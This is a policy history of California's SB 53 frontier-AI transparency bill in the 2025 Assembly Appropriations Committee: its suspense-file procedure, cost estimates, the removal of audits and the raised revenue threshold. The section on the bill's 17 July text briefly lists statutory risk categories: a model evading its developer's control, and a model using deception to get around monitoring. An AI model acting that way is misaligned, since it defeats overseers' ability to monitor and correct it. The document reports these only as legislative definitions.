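# SB 53 in the California Assembly Appropriations Committee, 2025

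## The committee, the suspense file and the bill that reached it

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires companies training the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or to more than $1 billion in damage. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had passed it on 29 August, on condition that a requirement for independent audits be removed and that the revenue threshold for covered companies rise from $100 million to $500 million.

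A bill in either chamber of the California legislature, the Assembly or the Senate, goes first to policy committees, which judge its merits. If it would cost the state money, it must then pass that chamber's appropriations committee before all the members vote on it. The way the Assembly Appropriations Committee works largely explains how it came to settle two matters that do not look like budget questions, an audit of a private company and a revenue figure that decides which companies a law covers.

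### The suspense file

Under the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *2025-26 Committee Rules*, any bill with a fiscal effect of $150,000 or more in any one year generally goes onto the suspense file, a list of bills that the committee holds and decides together at a later hearing. The effect can be a cost or a gain or loss of revenue, and it can fall on any fund. Members send a bill there by majority vote "without prejudice", meaning that the vote is not a judgment on the bill. Bills below the threshold can also go there if their main purpose is to create something like a task force or a study. The Senate's appropriations committee has its own suspense file with a lower threshold of $50,000, according to the news organisation CalMatters (2025).

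A bill that takes this route gets two hearings. At the first, its author (the legislator who carries it) may present it and bring witnesses, but the rules limit discussion to the bill's fiscal impact. At the second, the committee votes without taking testimony, and the author need not attend. Under the same rules, the committee "considers all of a bill's effects and implications", so members may base their votes on matters that the public cannot raise at the hearing. There is one safeguard against rewriting policy at this stage. If an author offers amendments that the committee thinks make major policy changes, the chair may, but need not, send the bill to the Rules Committee, which can return it to a policy committee.

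CalMatters reported in May 2025 that lawmakers decide each bill's fate in secret before the second hearing, then use the hearing to announce the results rapidly. The procedure began as a way to weigh costly proposals against one another, but CalMatters called it an "open secret" that lawmakers can also use the file to bury controversial bills quietly or satisfy powerful interests. That month the Assembly committee killed 35 percent of the 666 measures on its list. Buffy Wicks, the Oakland Democrat who chairs it, cited a $12 billion state deficit. Isaac Bryan, whose bill on ticket resale the committee postponed, complained that Wicks had never told him what was wrong with it. Wicks said her staff had been in touch with his office. The negotiation leaves no public record, so outsiders can't settle such a dispute.

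CalMatters' transcript of an earlier hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), gives an idea of the pace. Wicks had 315 bills to get through on 15 August 2024. She took one motion at the start and applied it to every later bill that was to pass. She read out a phrase or two for each bill and did almost all the talking.

There are four things she can announce, as Micheli (2023), in *Four Actions by the Appropriations Committees on Suspense Measures*, set out:

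- "Do pass" sends the bill to the full chamber as it stands.
- "Do pass as amended" sends it on provided that stated changes go into the text.
- "Hold in committee" stops it.
- A "two-year bill" stays in committee but can come back the following year, because the legislature works in two-year sessions.

Either the bill's author or the committee can choose the last of these four outcomes. About three-quarters of bills get off the suspense file in some form, according to the California Globe's *a look at recent suspense file actions*. SB 53 came up in the first year of a session, so all four outcomes were possible.

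For a contested bill, the second outcome matters most, because the committee can pass the bill but remove the part its opponents object to. The practice continues. KALW's *'Suspense files' on chopping block in Sacramento* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a bill against monopolistic behaviour got off the list only after the committee removed its private right of action, which would have let private parties sue. Wicks's announcements in 2024 distinguished bills passed "as amended" from those passed "with author's amendments". The second label sounds friendlier, but it doesn't show whether the author wanted the changes or accepted them to get the bill out of committee.

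### SB 1047 and the governor's working group

One of the bills that passed with author's amendments that day was SB 1047, Wiener's previous attempt to regulate advanced AI. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps by which training computation is measured. Before training, a developer would have had to adopt safety protocols, secure the model against theft and make sure it could be fully shut down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the following year, also lists outside audits, a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a new state Board of Frontier Models to oversee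 the scheme. Penalties for harm could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for repeat offences. When Appropriations passed the bill in August 2024, Wicks said publicly only that the amendments changed the reporting and auditing requirements and narrowed the provisions on CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster for AI research. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation based on empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

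Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models the same month to supply that analysis. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the college of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments on it, and released the final version on 17 June. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, sums up the report's approach as "trust, but verify" and acknowledges that it endorses no particular bill.

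Much of the report concerns what developers should disclose: the risks they find in their models, what they do about them, and how they justify a decision to release. The group also recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, modelled on adverse-event reporting in other fields. It suggested that whistleblower protections might extend to people who report a danger even when no existing law has been broken. The report also discusses assessment of models by outside parties and "scoping", or which developers a rule should cover. The group asked policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond that already posed by earlier technologies such as search engines.

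### SB 53 from January to July 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 as a placeholder on 7 January 2025, five months before the final report. The filed text, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), is a single sentence declaring an intent to legislate on frontier models, possibly drawing on the working group's findings. The official summary marked the bill as not needing fiscal committee review.

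Wiener's amendments of 27 February gave the bill its substance. They added protections for employees of AI developers who reported a critical risk, and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute. The bill now applied to anyone who had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing. Three advocacy groups, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that some supporters of AI safety legislation were disappointed that SB 1047's reporting and auditing duties had not come back. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, notes that the committee had received no timely opposition.

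LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the bill passed easily through the Senate. Two policy committees passed it 13 to 0. The Senate's appropriations committee put it on its own suspense file on 21 April and released it with amendments on 23 May, 6 to 0. The full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee followed on 1 July, 12 to 0. All these votes were on a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, before any senator had voted on the duties that made the bill famous. Later Assembly analyses of SB 53 list the Senate's 37 to 0 vote at the top, and a reader could easily mistake it for unanimous support of those duties.

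Wiener added those duties on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, when he amended the bill to make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups responded by opposing the bill unless he amended it again. They argued, among other things, that its definitions were vague and that detailed disclosure of security practices would help attackers. They also objected to the Attorney General's power to redraw the law's scope. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. In its letter, it criticized at length a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which Wiener had already replaced with one of 10^26 operations. Secure AI Project and its allies replied in effect that the bill would require companies to do little more than they had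 already promised to do voluntarily.

On 16 July the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, passed the bill with a long list of amendments that Wiener had accepted. The vote was 10 to 0, with five members not voting, according to the committee's tally sheet, *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025), which names the ten members in favour. Open States' *Vote on SB 53* (2025) lists them as nine Democrats and one Republican. LegiScan's list of roll calls also has 10 to 0, but its history line gives 9 to 0, as does Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Bloomberg Law published its story shortly after noon in Sacramento, so the lower figure may be an early count that missed a late vote, though that is a guess.

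Wicks, who also sits on the Privacy Committee, was among the five who did not vote on SB 53. She voted on 13 of the 15 bills on the sheet that day, missing SB 53 and one other. Legislators miss votes for many ordinary reasons, and the sheet does not list reasons for any member.

### The text of 17 July

The clerks wrote the Privacy Committee's amendments into the bill the next day and sent it to Appropriations. This version applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had annual gross revenues above $100 million. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The count included later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. From 2027 the Attorney General could update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but only to ensure that it still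 applied to well-resourced companies at the frontier.

Each large developer had to write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol, an account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The bill defined that risk as a foreseeable and material one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, down from 100 in the 8 July version, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from one of four listed capabilities:

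- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out or assisting a cyberattack;
- conduct with little human involvement that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- evading the control of the developer or user.

The protocol had to state the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous and what it would do on reaching them. It also had to cover the security of unreleased models, the risks from using models inside the company, and whether the developer could promptly shut down the copies it controlled. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while SB 53 required them only to state whether they could. The state likewise set no standard for what counted as safe enough. Developers would be "defining their own safety protocols," as Bauer-Kahan told the July hearing, and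 would then have to follow them.

The developer also had to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving the results of its risk assessments and its reasons for releasing the model. It could redact trade secrets and security details if it kept the full version for five years and, where it safely could, described what it had removed. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the protocol were violations in themselves.

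The bill required developers to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering them. These included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), a loss of control that caused injury, a model using deception to get around its developer's monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this, and a model crossing one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer had to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public could also report incidents, and from 2027 the Attorney General would publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year.

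Only the Attorney General could sue over breaches of these duties. The 8 July version had left the penalties blank, and the Privacy Committee filled them in on a scale that depended on what the developer knew and how much danger it created:

| Maximum civil penalty per violation | No material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | Material risk of one of these |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing | $10,000 | $100,000 |
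| Knowing | $100,000 | $1 million; $10 million for any later violation |

A developer could avoid a fine for a first violation of the mildest kind, such as publishing a document late, by correcting it within 30 days. The $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger more than once.

The bill also kept its older provisions. Employees and contractors who reported a catastrophic risk could sue over retaliation, and developers had to give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. A 14-member consortium would plan CalCompute by January 2027 if the legislature funded it. The Privacy Committee had also added a yearly audit, starting in 2030, in which an independent firm would check whether a developer was following its own protocol. The audit requirement and the $100 million revenue threshold had been in the bill for six weeks when the Appropriations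 Committee voted on it.

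## The August 2025 hearings: costs, amendments and vote

### What the bill would cost the state

Annika Carlson, who works for the Assembly Appropriations Committee, prepared its fiscal analysis of SB 53 for the hearing on 20 August. Her analysis listed five cost items, only two of which included an agency's estimate.

The main ongoing cost fell on the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads. The department expected to spend about $1.1 million in the 2025-26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. They would set up the incident-reporting system, review the reports, investigate, publish the annual summaries and take violators to court. The department said it could not absorb the cost and would need new money from the legislature to carry out the bill.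 The estimate may have been incomplete, because the bill did not clearly assign enforcement of its whistleblower protections to any agency, and Carlson noted that some of that work might also fall to the department.

The Government Operations Agency, which would host the consortium planning CalCompute, estimated that the plan would cost $2.5 million for contractors, infrastructure planning and staff, without giving a breakdown. Carlson estimated between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars. The consortium's members would be unpaid, but their expenses could add thousands or low tens of thousands of dollars.

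She could not estimate the total of the remaining costs. If the University of California hosted CalCompute, it might need state money for any operating costs that private donations did not cover. The Labor Commissioner would have to pursue whistleblower violations, at a cost that depended on how many there were. The courts would have to hear the cases, at about $1,000 per hour of courtroom time. California does not fund its courts by workload, so extra cases would not automatically bring more funding, but they would add to the pressure for it.

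The Department of Justice's first-year estimate alone was more than seven times the suspense file's $150,000 threshold.

### What supporters and opponents had told the committee

Supporters had already given Wicks a different account of the costs. Their letter of 7 August, which Encode (2025) published, has 34 signatories, including the bill's three sponsors, AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and the California Federation of Labor Unions. They argued that CalCompute added no cost because it would take effect only if the legislature funded it. This is fair up to a point, since legislators could decline to pay.

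The signatories accepted that incident reporting, enforcement and any future rulemaking would cost the state something, but said that a civil penalty would more than recover it. Only the largest fines would do so. One penalty of $10 million would cover the Department of Justice's estimated costs for five years. At $10,000, the maximum for the mildest violations, the state would need 200 fines to cover one year. If every developer obeyed the law, the state would collect no penalties, but the department would still have to pay its eight staff.

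Most of the letter matches the bill to four of the working group's recommendations, none of them about audits. The signatories mentioned the audits in one sentence, as something that would start in 2030. They did not mention the $100 million revenue threshold, and described the covered companies only by how much computing power they used. Supporters need not argue for every provision in a letter to a fiscal committee, but Wicks would have found no argument in this one for the audits or the threshold.

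Carlson named the California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, and TechNet, a technology trade group, as opponents but did not give their arguments. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had objected to vague definitions and detailed disclosure, and in a letter of 12 July they also complained that the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents left no time to investigate. None of these objections concerned the bill's cost to the state. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists eight opponents, all business associations, and nearly 50 supporters, including the University of California. Senate staff verified that list on 9 September, so some of the groups may have taken their positions after the committee voted.

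### 20 August: onto the suspense file

SB 53 was one of 274 bills the committee had to consider on 20 August, but people had come to argue about ACA 8, a constitutional amendment to let California redraw its congressional districts in response to Texas. CalMatters's transcript opens with a long and bitter debate on that amendment. Members of the public could give only their name, organisation and position on bills going to the suspense file without a presentation by their author.

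Late in the hearing, Wicks interrupted these comments so that Wiener could present SB 627, which would stop law enforcement officers, including federal agents, from hiding their faces. Wiener seems to have waived his presentation of SB 53. The committee placed SB 53 on the suspense file, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense Calendar* (2025) lists it by number and author among ten pages of other bills.

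Cost does not seem to strictly determine which measures go to the suspense file. Tom Lackey, a Republican assemblymember, said that day he was confused that the redistricting measures were not going there, although they would reportedly cost the state $200 million. The committee passed one of them, ACA 8, at the same hearing, while SB 53, with estimated costs of a few million dollars, waited nine days for a decision. Wicks had an obvious reason to move quickly on redistricting, because Democrats wanted the special election on 4 November.

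### 29 August: the announcement and the vote

Wicks opened the second hearing by saying that the state's financial outlook was still very difficult and that the committee had kept this "top of mind" while reviewing the 261 bills on the file. According to CalMatters's transcript, she again used a single motion for all the bills that were to pass, and read the list in alphabetical order by author, which put Wiener near the end. She announced the result for SB 53 in one sentence without giving reasons, and nobody debated it.

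The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025), the official results sheet, has the same wording. The bill was to pass "as amended to strike the third-party audit requirement" and to raise the threshold for a covered developer from $100 million to $500 million. Wicks did not say that the threshold referred to annual revenue, and the sheet omits this too, although a reader could infer it from the July text. Wicks said at the hearing that in most cases the wording of the amendments would be available on Tuesday or later. LegiScan dates the amended text of SB 53 to that Tuesday, 2 September, four days after the vote.

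Wicks ended the item by saying that the bill was out "with Republicans not voting", but the official count is 11 to 1, with three members not recorded. According to the roll call in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's updated September analysis, all 11 Democrats voted for the bill, including Patrick Ahrens, who was filling in for Gregg Hart that day. Of the four Republicans, Kate Sanchez, Diane Dixon and Tri Ta cast no recorded vote, and David Tangipa voted no. Tangipa does not speak in the transcript, so he presumably had his vote entered separately, and he gave no reason at the hearing for opposing SB 53.

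The three missing votes are weak evidence of what Republicans thought of the bill. Wicks used the same phrase for dozens of other bills, and the committee was amending almost all of them. Sanchez and Dixon had both voted for SB 53 in the Judiciary Committee on 1 July, when it still dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Dixon had supported it again in the Privacy Committee on 16 July, when it also included the audits.

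### The other AI bills that day

The committee sent 190 of the 261 bills to the full Assembly, or 73 percent. Its results sheet shows no single line on AI:

| Bill | Subject | Result on 29 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Passed unamended |
| SB 503 | AI in health care | Passed unamended |
| SB 11 | AI technology | Passed with author's amendments: a definition and technical changes |
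| SB 524 | Police reports written with AI | Passed with author's amendments: definitions, and how long to keep the audit trail |
| SB 53 | Developers of AI models | Passed as amended: audits removed, threshold raised |
| SB 7 | Automated decision systems at work | Passed as amended: appeal process removed, employers' duties narrowed, exemption for collective bargaining agreements added |
| SB 833 | Human oversight of critical infrastructure | Two-year bill |
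| SB 69 | AI programme at the Department of Justice | Held in committee |

SB 7 is the closest parallel to SB 53. Both bills placed duties on private companies, and both lost a way of checking on those companies, an outside audit in SB 53 and a worker's appeal in SB 7. But the committee did not weaken every AI bill that business might dislike. It passed SB 243 and SB 503 untouched, though they placed duties on chatbot companies and health care providers. The result for SB 69, which would have given a state department a new programme to run, best fits Wicks's opening remarks about money.

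### Does cost explain the amendments?

Cost explains why SB 53 was on the suspense file, but it explains the removal of the audits much less well. Developers, not the state, would have had to hire the auditors, starting in 2030. The Attorney General would then have received a short summary of each audit, included this material in an annual report, and had the power to sue an auditor for up to $10,000 per violation. This would have taken some work, but Carlson did not estimate its cost separately. The Department of Justice's estimate also stays at $2 million a year, even after the audits would have begun in 2030. Removing the audits could therefore save little or nothing in the years of tight budgets that Wicks had described.

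The higher threshold is easier to defend on budget grounds. With fewer companies covered, the state would have fewer incident reports to review and fewer possible violators to investigate. The savings are unclear because Carlson did not estimate how many companies the bill covered or how many would drop out at $500 million. The department would have needed a reporting system at either threshold. The committee did not change the CalCompute plan, which had the largest single figure in the analysis.

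Some of the committee's other amendments that day were plainly fiscal. It removed the appropriations from a bill for a study of tariffs, and it dropped a requirement that the state Energy Commission develop a strategy on shifting electricity use. Others had no obvious link to state spending, such as lowering a proposed cap on car dealers' document fees to $260 and shortening the period over which workers could recover wages under the Equal Pay Act. Removing SB 53's audits looks more like the fee and wage amendments. The committee's treatment of the bill was therefore not unusual, but budget concerns don't explain it very well.

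By the time of the September cost analysis, the legislature had amended the bill again. The amendments moved incident reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and assigned the Department of Technology a yearly review of the bill's definitions. The updated analysis put the emergency office's running costs at possibly low millions of dollars a year, plus significant one-time costs. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands a year. The Department of Justice might need at least low hundreds of thousands if it hired enforcement staff. The estimate for CalCompute had not changed.

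The bill therefore looked about as expensive without the audits and with the higher threshold as it had before. The later amendments make this an imperfect comparison, since a saving from the August changes could have disappeared under the cost of the new arrangements. (An earlier version of the September analysis, also from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, simply reprints Carlson's August figures beside the new text, so it is no help here.)

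### Who asked for them?

The best clue, the wording of the results sheet, suggests that SB 53's amendments came from the committee. The sheet marks many bills as passing "with author's amendments", including four of Wiener's (SB 41, SB 59, SB 71 and SB 378), but marks SB 53 only "as amended". In 2024 the committee had passed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, with author's amendments.

This reading is uncertain. The sheet also marks SB 63, Wiener's transit tax bill, "as amended", and that amendment added an urgency clause, which lets a law take effect at once and which an author could easily want. The entries for SB 640 and SB 24 refer instead to "committee amendments", and the sheet defines neither term. If staff used "committee amendments" for changes the committee itself made, "as amended" may have covered changes from various sources, including ones the author had negotiated.

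Neither Wicks's remarks at the hearing nor the later floor analyses identify anyone who asked for the two changes. Wicks did explain the decision that day to hold another of Wiener's bills, which was meant to speed up work on high-speed rail. She told LAist that the bill was "still a major work in progress", and Wiener called the decision "unfortunate". The records of the SB 53 decision contain no similar comments from either of them, so they do not show whether Wiener resisted the amendments, accepted them to get the bill passed or wanted them himself.

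Technology companies and their trade groups are the most likely to have pressed for the removal of the audits. Bloomberg Law reported in July that the Privacy Committee had advanced the bill with the new audit requirement despite the industry's objections, and that more negotiations would follow. Industry pressure explains the change to the threshold less well. In a letter on the September text, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for recent improvements but still objected to a test based on a developer's size. They wanted the bill to follow a model's risk, regardless of who built it, and said they had taken the same position on SB 1047. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million kept a test based on size. The increase helped any developer with revenue between the old and new thresholds, but no such company appears on the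 Senate's list of opponents.

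## The audit requirement and the revenue threshold

The Privacy Committee first added both provisions to SB 53, with Wiener's agreement, six weeks before the Appropriations Committee removed one and changed the other. John Bennett gave reasons for the additions in his 16 July analysis for the Privacy Committee, but the Appropriations Committee did not explain its changes.

### What the auditor would have checked

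The auditor would have reported whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol over the past year, and where it had not. The auditor would also have listed any parts of the protocol too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. This mattered because developers wrote their own rules, and a promise only to take appropriate measures would be hard to break.

The audit team had to include someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. The developer had to show the auditors everything it had produced to comply with the law, plus any other material they reasonably needed.

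Very little of this would have reached the public. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days of finishing. The bill exempted these summaries from California's public records law. The Attorney General could share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but could publish only anonymised and aggregated information from them, so Californians might have learned that a developer had failed its audit but not which one.

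The audits would mainly have helped the Attorney General find violations. A developer that ignored its protocol would have broken the law with or without an audit, but without one the state would have had to find out another way, perhaps from a whistleblower or after an accident. That is roughly the situation under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A company with revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for not following its own published rules, but nobody outside the company is responsible for checking whether it follows them.

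Auditors also would not have had to judge whether the protocol was any good, so a developer with a weak but clearly written one could have passed every year. Bennett hoped for an auditing industry that could evaluate whether developers were using appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk, but the amendment did not require this. It did not specify who would set the auditors' standards either. SB 1047 would have given that job to its Board of Frontier Models, but SB 53 had no such board.

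### Why the audits would have started in 2030

The committee already knew the idea from SB 1047 and from two bills on AI auditing that Bauer-Kahan was carrying that year, AB 1018 and AB 1405. Bennett compared SB 53 with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which had passed both houses of the state legislature and was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. He thought New York's audit requirement was arguably the most significant difference between the two bills.

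One objection was that hardly anyone could do the audits. People who commented on the working group's draft in March 2025 had said that the field lacked agreed standards and a developed science of measurement, and that outsiders struggled to get access to the models they wanted to test. The group recorded these doubts in its final report. Bennett accepted that the market was underdeveloped but said that a 2030 start would give it four years to grow. He also argued that government should help create markets that serve the public when economic forces do not. A firm deciding in 2026 whether to train AI auditors could have counted on having customers by 2030.

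This answers the objection fairly well. If the field had still not been ready by 2028 or 2029, the legislature could have postponed the requirement before any developer had to hire an auditor. An immature market is therefore a better argument for a late start, which the bill already had, than for deleting the requirement. But a deadline creates demand for audits more reliably than it creates good standards, and without good standards the first audits might have been little more than paperwork.

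### Testing a model and auditing a company

The doubts that the working group recorded were mostly about risk evaluations, while the bill called for compliance audits. A risk evaluation tests a model, for example to see whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised, such as running that weapons test before every release. A company could pass its audit and still release a dangerous model if its protocol allowed this. Checking records also takes less new science than measuring what a model can do, so the shortage of evaluation methods was a weaker objection to SB 53's audits than it may have seemed. The group noted that some commenters had called evaluations "audits", which explains part of the confusion.

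The working group mainly recommended that third parties evaluate risks. It argued that developers can disclose only what they know, and that they do not fully understand the risks of their own technology. It said that thousands of outsiders were willing to test models, far more people than any company has on its internal team. They would also bring more varied backgrounds, and so notice different problems, and would have no commercial ties to the developer. The group cited the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harm, and argued that independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence and limited the long-term damage.

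The report also offers some support for compliance audits. The group wrote that third-party verification would let companies demonstrate that they followed best practices, which might reduce their legal liability, and would encourage a "race to the top" on safety. The audits that the Privacy Committee added to SB 53 are close to this, but the auditor would have applied the company's own standards rather than best practices set outside the company. Bennett presented the audits as implementing the group's recommendations, but it would be more accurate to call them a reasonable extension.

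The bill's standard of independence was also looser than the group's. The group distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", whom developers pay to evaluate their models. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays seems similar to those contractors. Financial auditors work under the same arrangement, but they must follow professional standards and answer to regulators. SB 53 would have prohibited auditors from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting material facts, but the fine for doing so might have been small compared with the fee for auditing a frontier AI company.

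The July text had separate rules for risk evaluation. It required developers to explain in their protocols how far they would use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If they hired an outside evaluator, they had to publish the results, how much access the evaluator had before release, and any limits on what the evaluator could tell the public. The Appropriations Committee's amendments did not mention these rules, and a weaker version is in the enacted law. A large company must now describe its approach to using third parties and summarise how far they were involved in assessing each new model. It can apparently report that they were not involved. Neither the July text nor the law requires a developer to allow outside testing, the activity that the working group actually recommended.

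### The $100 million figure

When Wiener added the safety duties on 8 July, the bill's coverage depended on computing power alone. MultiState pointed out that, unlike New York's bill, it had no dollar threshold. New York's applied to models that had cost at least $100 million to train. The Privacy Committee then added the revenue test. Bennett took the test's $100 million figure from a proposal for transparency rules published on 7 July by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had therefore suggested the threshold for a law meant for companies like itself, though Bennett cited the proposal openly.

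He gave two reasons for the change, and only the second holds up. The first was the working group's warning that computing power is an imperfect way to decide which developers to regulate, and may work best as an easy first filter for finding those who deserve a closer look. A revenue test does little about this, because it can only exempt companies from the law and cannot extend it to a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

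His other reason was to avoid burdening small startups. The revenue test does that, but it is less clear how many startups needed the help. According to the 8 July text, the computing threshold captured only "highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. Secure AI Project and its allies likewise told the committee, before the bill had a revenue test, that it would impose no burden on smaller companies. A company can spend investors' money on an enormous training run before it has many customers, so the companies that the revenue threshold helped had low sales but did not necessarily lack resources.

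### The case against measuring company size

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had already objected to regulating by developer size. In their July letter, they argued that the working group had confirmed that small companies may create powerful models that pose safety risks. They also cited the group's criticism of measures such as spending on computing. They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a smaller company with an influential model, and quoted Newsom's veto message on SB 1047. They argued that the bill covered safe large models while missing unsafe small ones.

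The trade groups used the report selectively. The working group said that no single threshold is adequate and that policymakers should be able to replace a measure altogether as the technology changes. But it also thought training compute might be the most attractive measure of its kind, because dataset size and monetary cost are hard to compare across developers. It warned against relying on a crude measure but did not reject such measures.

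The letter also addressed the 8 July text, which defined a "large developer" only by computing power. The Privacy Committee then added a test based on the company's size, which made the trade groups' objection stronger than it had been when they raised it.

This objection is awkward for an industry group, however. If small developers can be dangerous, the natural remedy is to regulate them too, yet the group also complained about compliance costs in the same letter. Chamber of Progress similarly warned both that the bill might miss small, risky models and that its safety protocols would heavily burden startups. Both groups would probably answer that they wanted a law triggered by what a model can do, which would exempt most small companies. That proposal is serious, but developers usually have to test a model to learn what it can do, so the law would still need a rule about who must test.

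The legislature mostly replied that regulating smaller developers could wait. In the enacted findings, it concedes that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and says that additional legislation may be needed then. The July text went a little further by requiring the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal promptly if the office concluded that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The office could not bring those developers under the law by itself.

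A revenue test has practical merits. The working group wanted policymakers to consider how early a developer can tell whether a rule applies, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training a model, but the figure is harder for outsiders to verify because many AI developers are private companies that need not publish their accounts. These merits don't make revenue a good guide to danger, but a legislature that wants to exempt small businesses needs some measure of their size.

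I can find no comparable argument for $500 million.

In their September analysis, the Privacy Committee's staff listed the higher threshold and the loss of the audits among more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". They did not say whose concerns these were.

### Three developers under three texts

Three hypothetical companies have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Their annual revenues are $80 million, $300 million and $900 million, and none belongs to a larger group.

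| Annual revenue | 17 July text | 2 September text | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | No duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties, with audits from 2030 | No duties | Basic duties |
| $900 million | All duties, with audits from 2030 | All duties, without audits | Basic and additional duties, without audits |

The $300 million company's position changed the most. The 2 September text, which carried out the Appropriations Committee's amendments, removed all the duties the company had in the July version. According to the official digest of the September text, reproduced by CalMatters, the rules on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers apply only to a "large developer". The Assembly floor analysis confirms that this now meant a developer with revenue above $500 million.

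The floor analysis's summary mentions a duty on operators of computing clusters, which was part of SB 1047, and the analysis describes the whistleblower rules as covering any "developer", using wording from the spring version of SB 53. Both look like leftovers, so the digest is the better guide to who had which duties.

Three days later, Wiener's bill had two tiers of developers. It defined a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million. LegiScan records no amendments after 5 September, so the law that Newsom signed has the same scope.

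The $80 million and $300 million companies now have the same basic duties. They must report critical safety incidents. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. They must also publish a short transparency report with each new model, with details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The report need not cover catastrophic risk.

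The $900 million company must do all this and also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the new name for the safety and security protocol. It must add summaries of its risk assessments to its transparency reports, send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, and give safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

The 5 September text restored some of the duties that the $300 million company had lost, and it left the $80 million company with more duties than it had in July. This partly addresses the worry about small but dangerous developers, because the state should now receive reports of their worst incidents. Enforcement is weaker for these companies, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The law sets no fine for a smaller company that fails to report an incident, though its employees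 can still sue over retaliation.

The July text counted only the developer's own revenue, while the enacted law also counts that of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls or that share an owner with it. Under the enacted law, the $80 million company would become a large frontier developer if a corporation with billions in sales bought it.

### What New York and Illinois did

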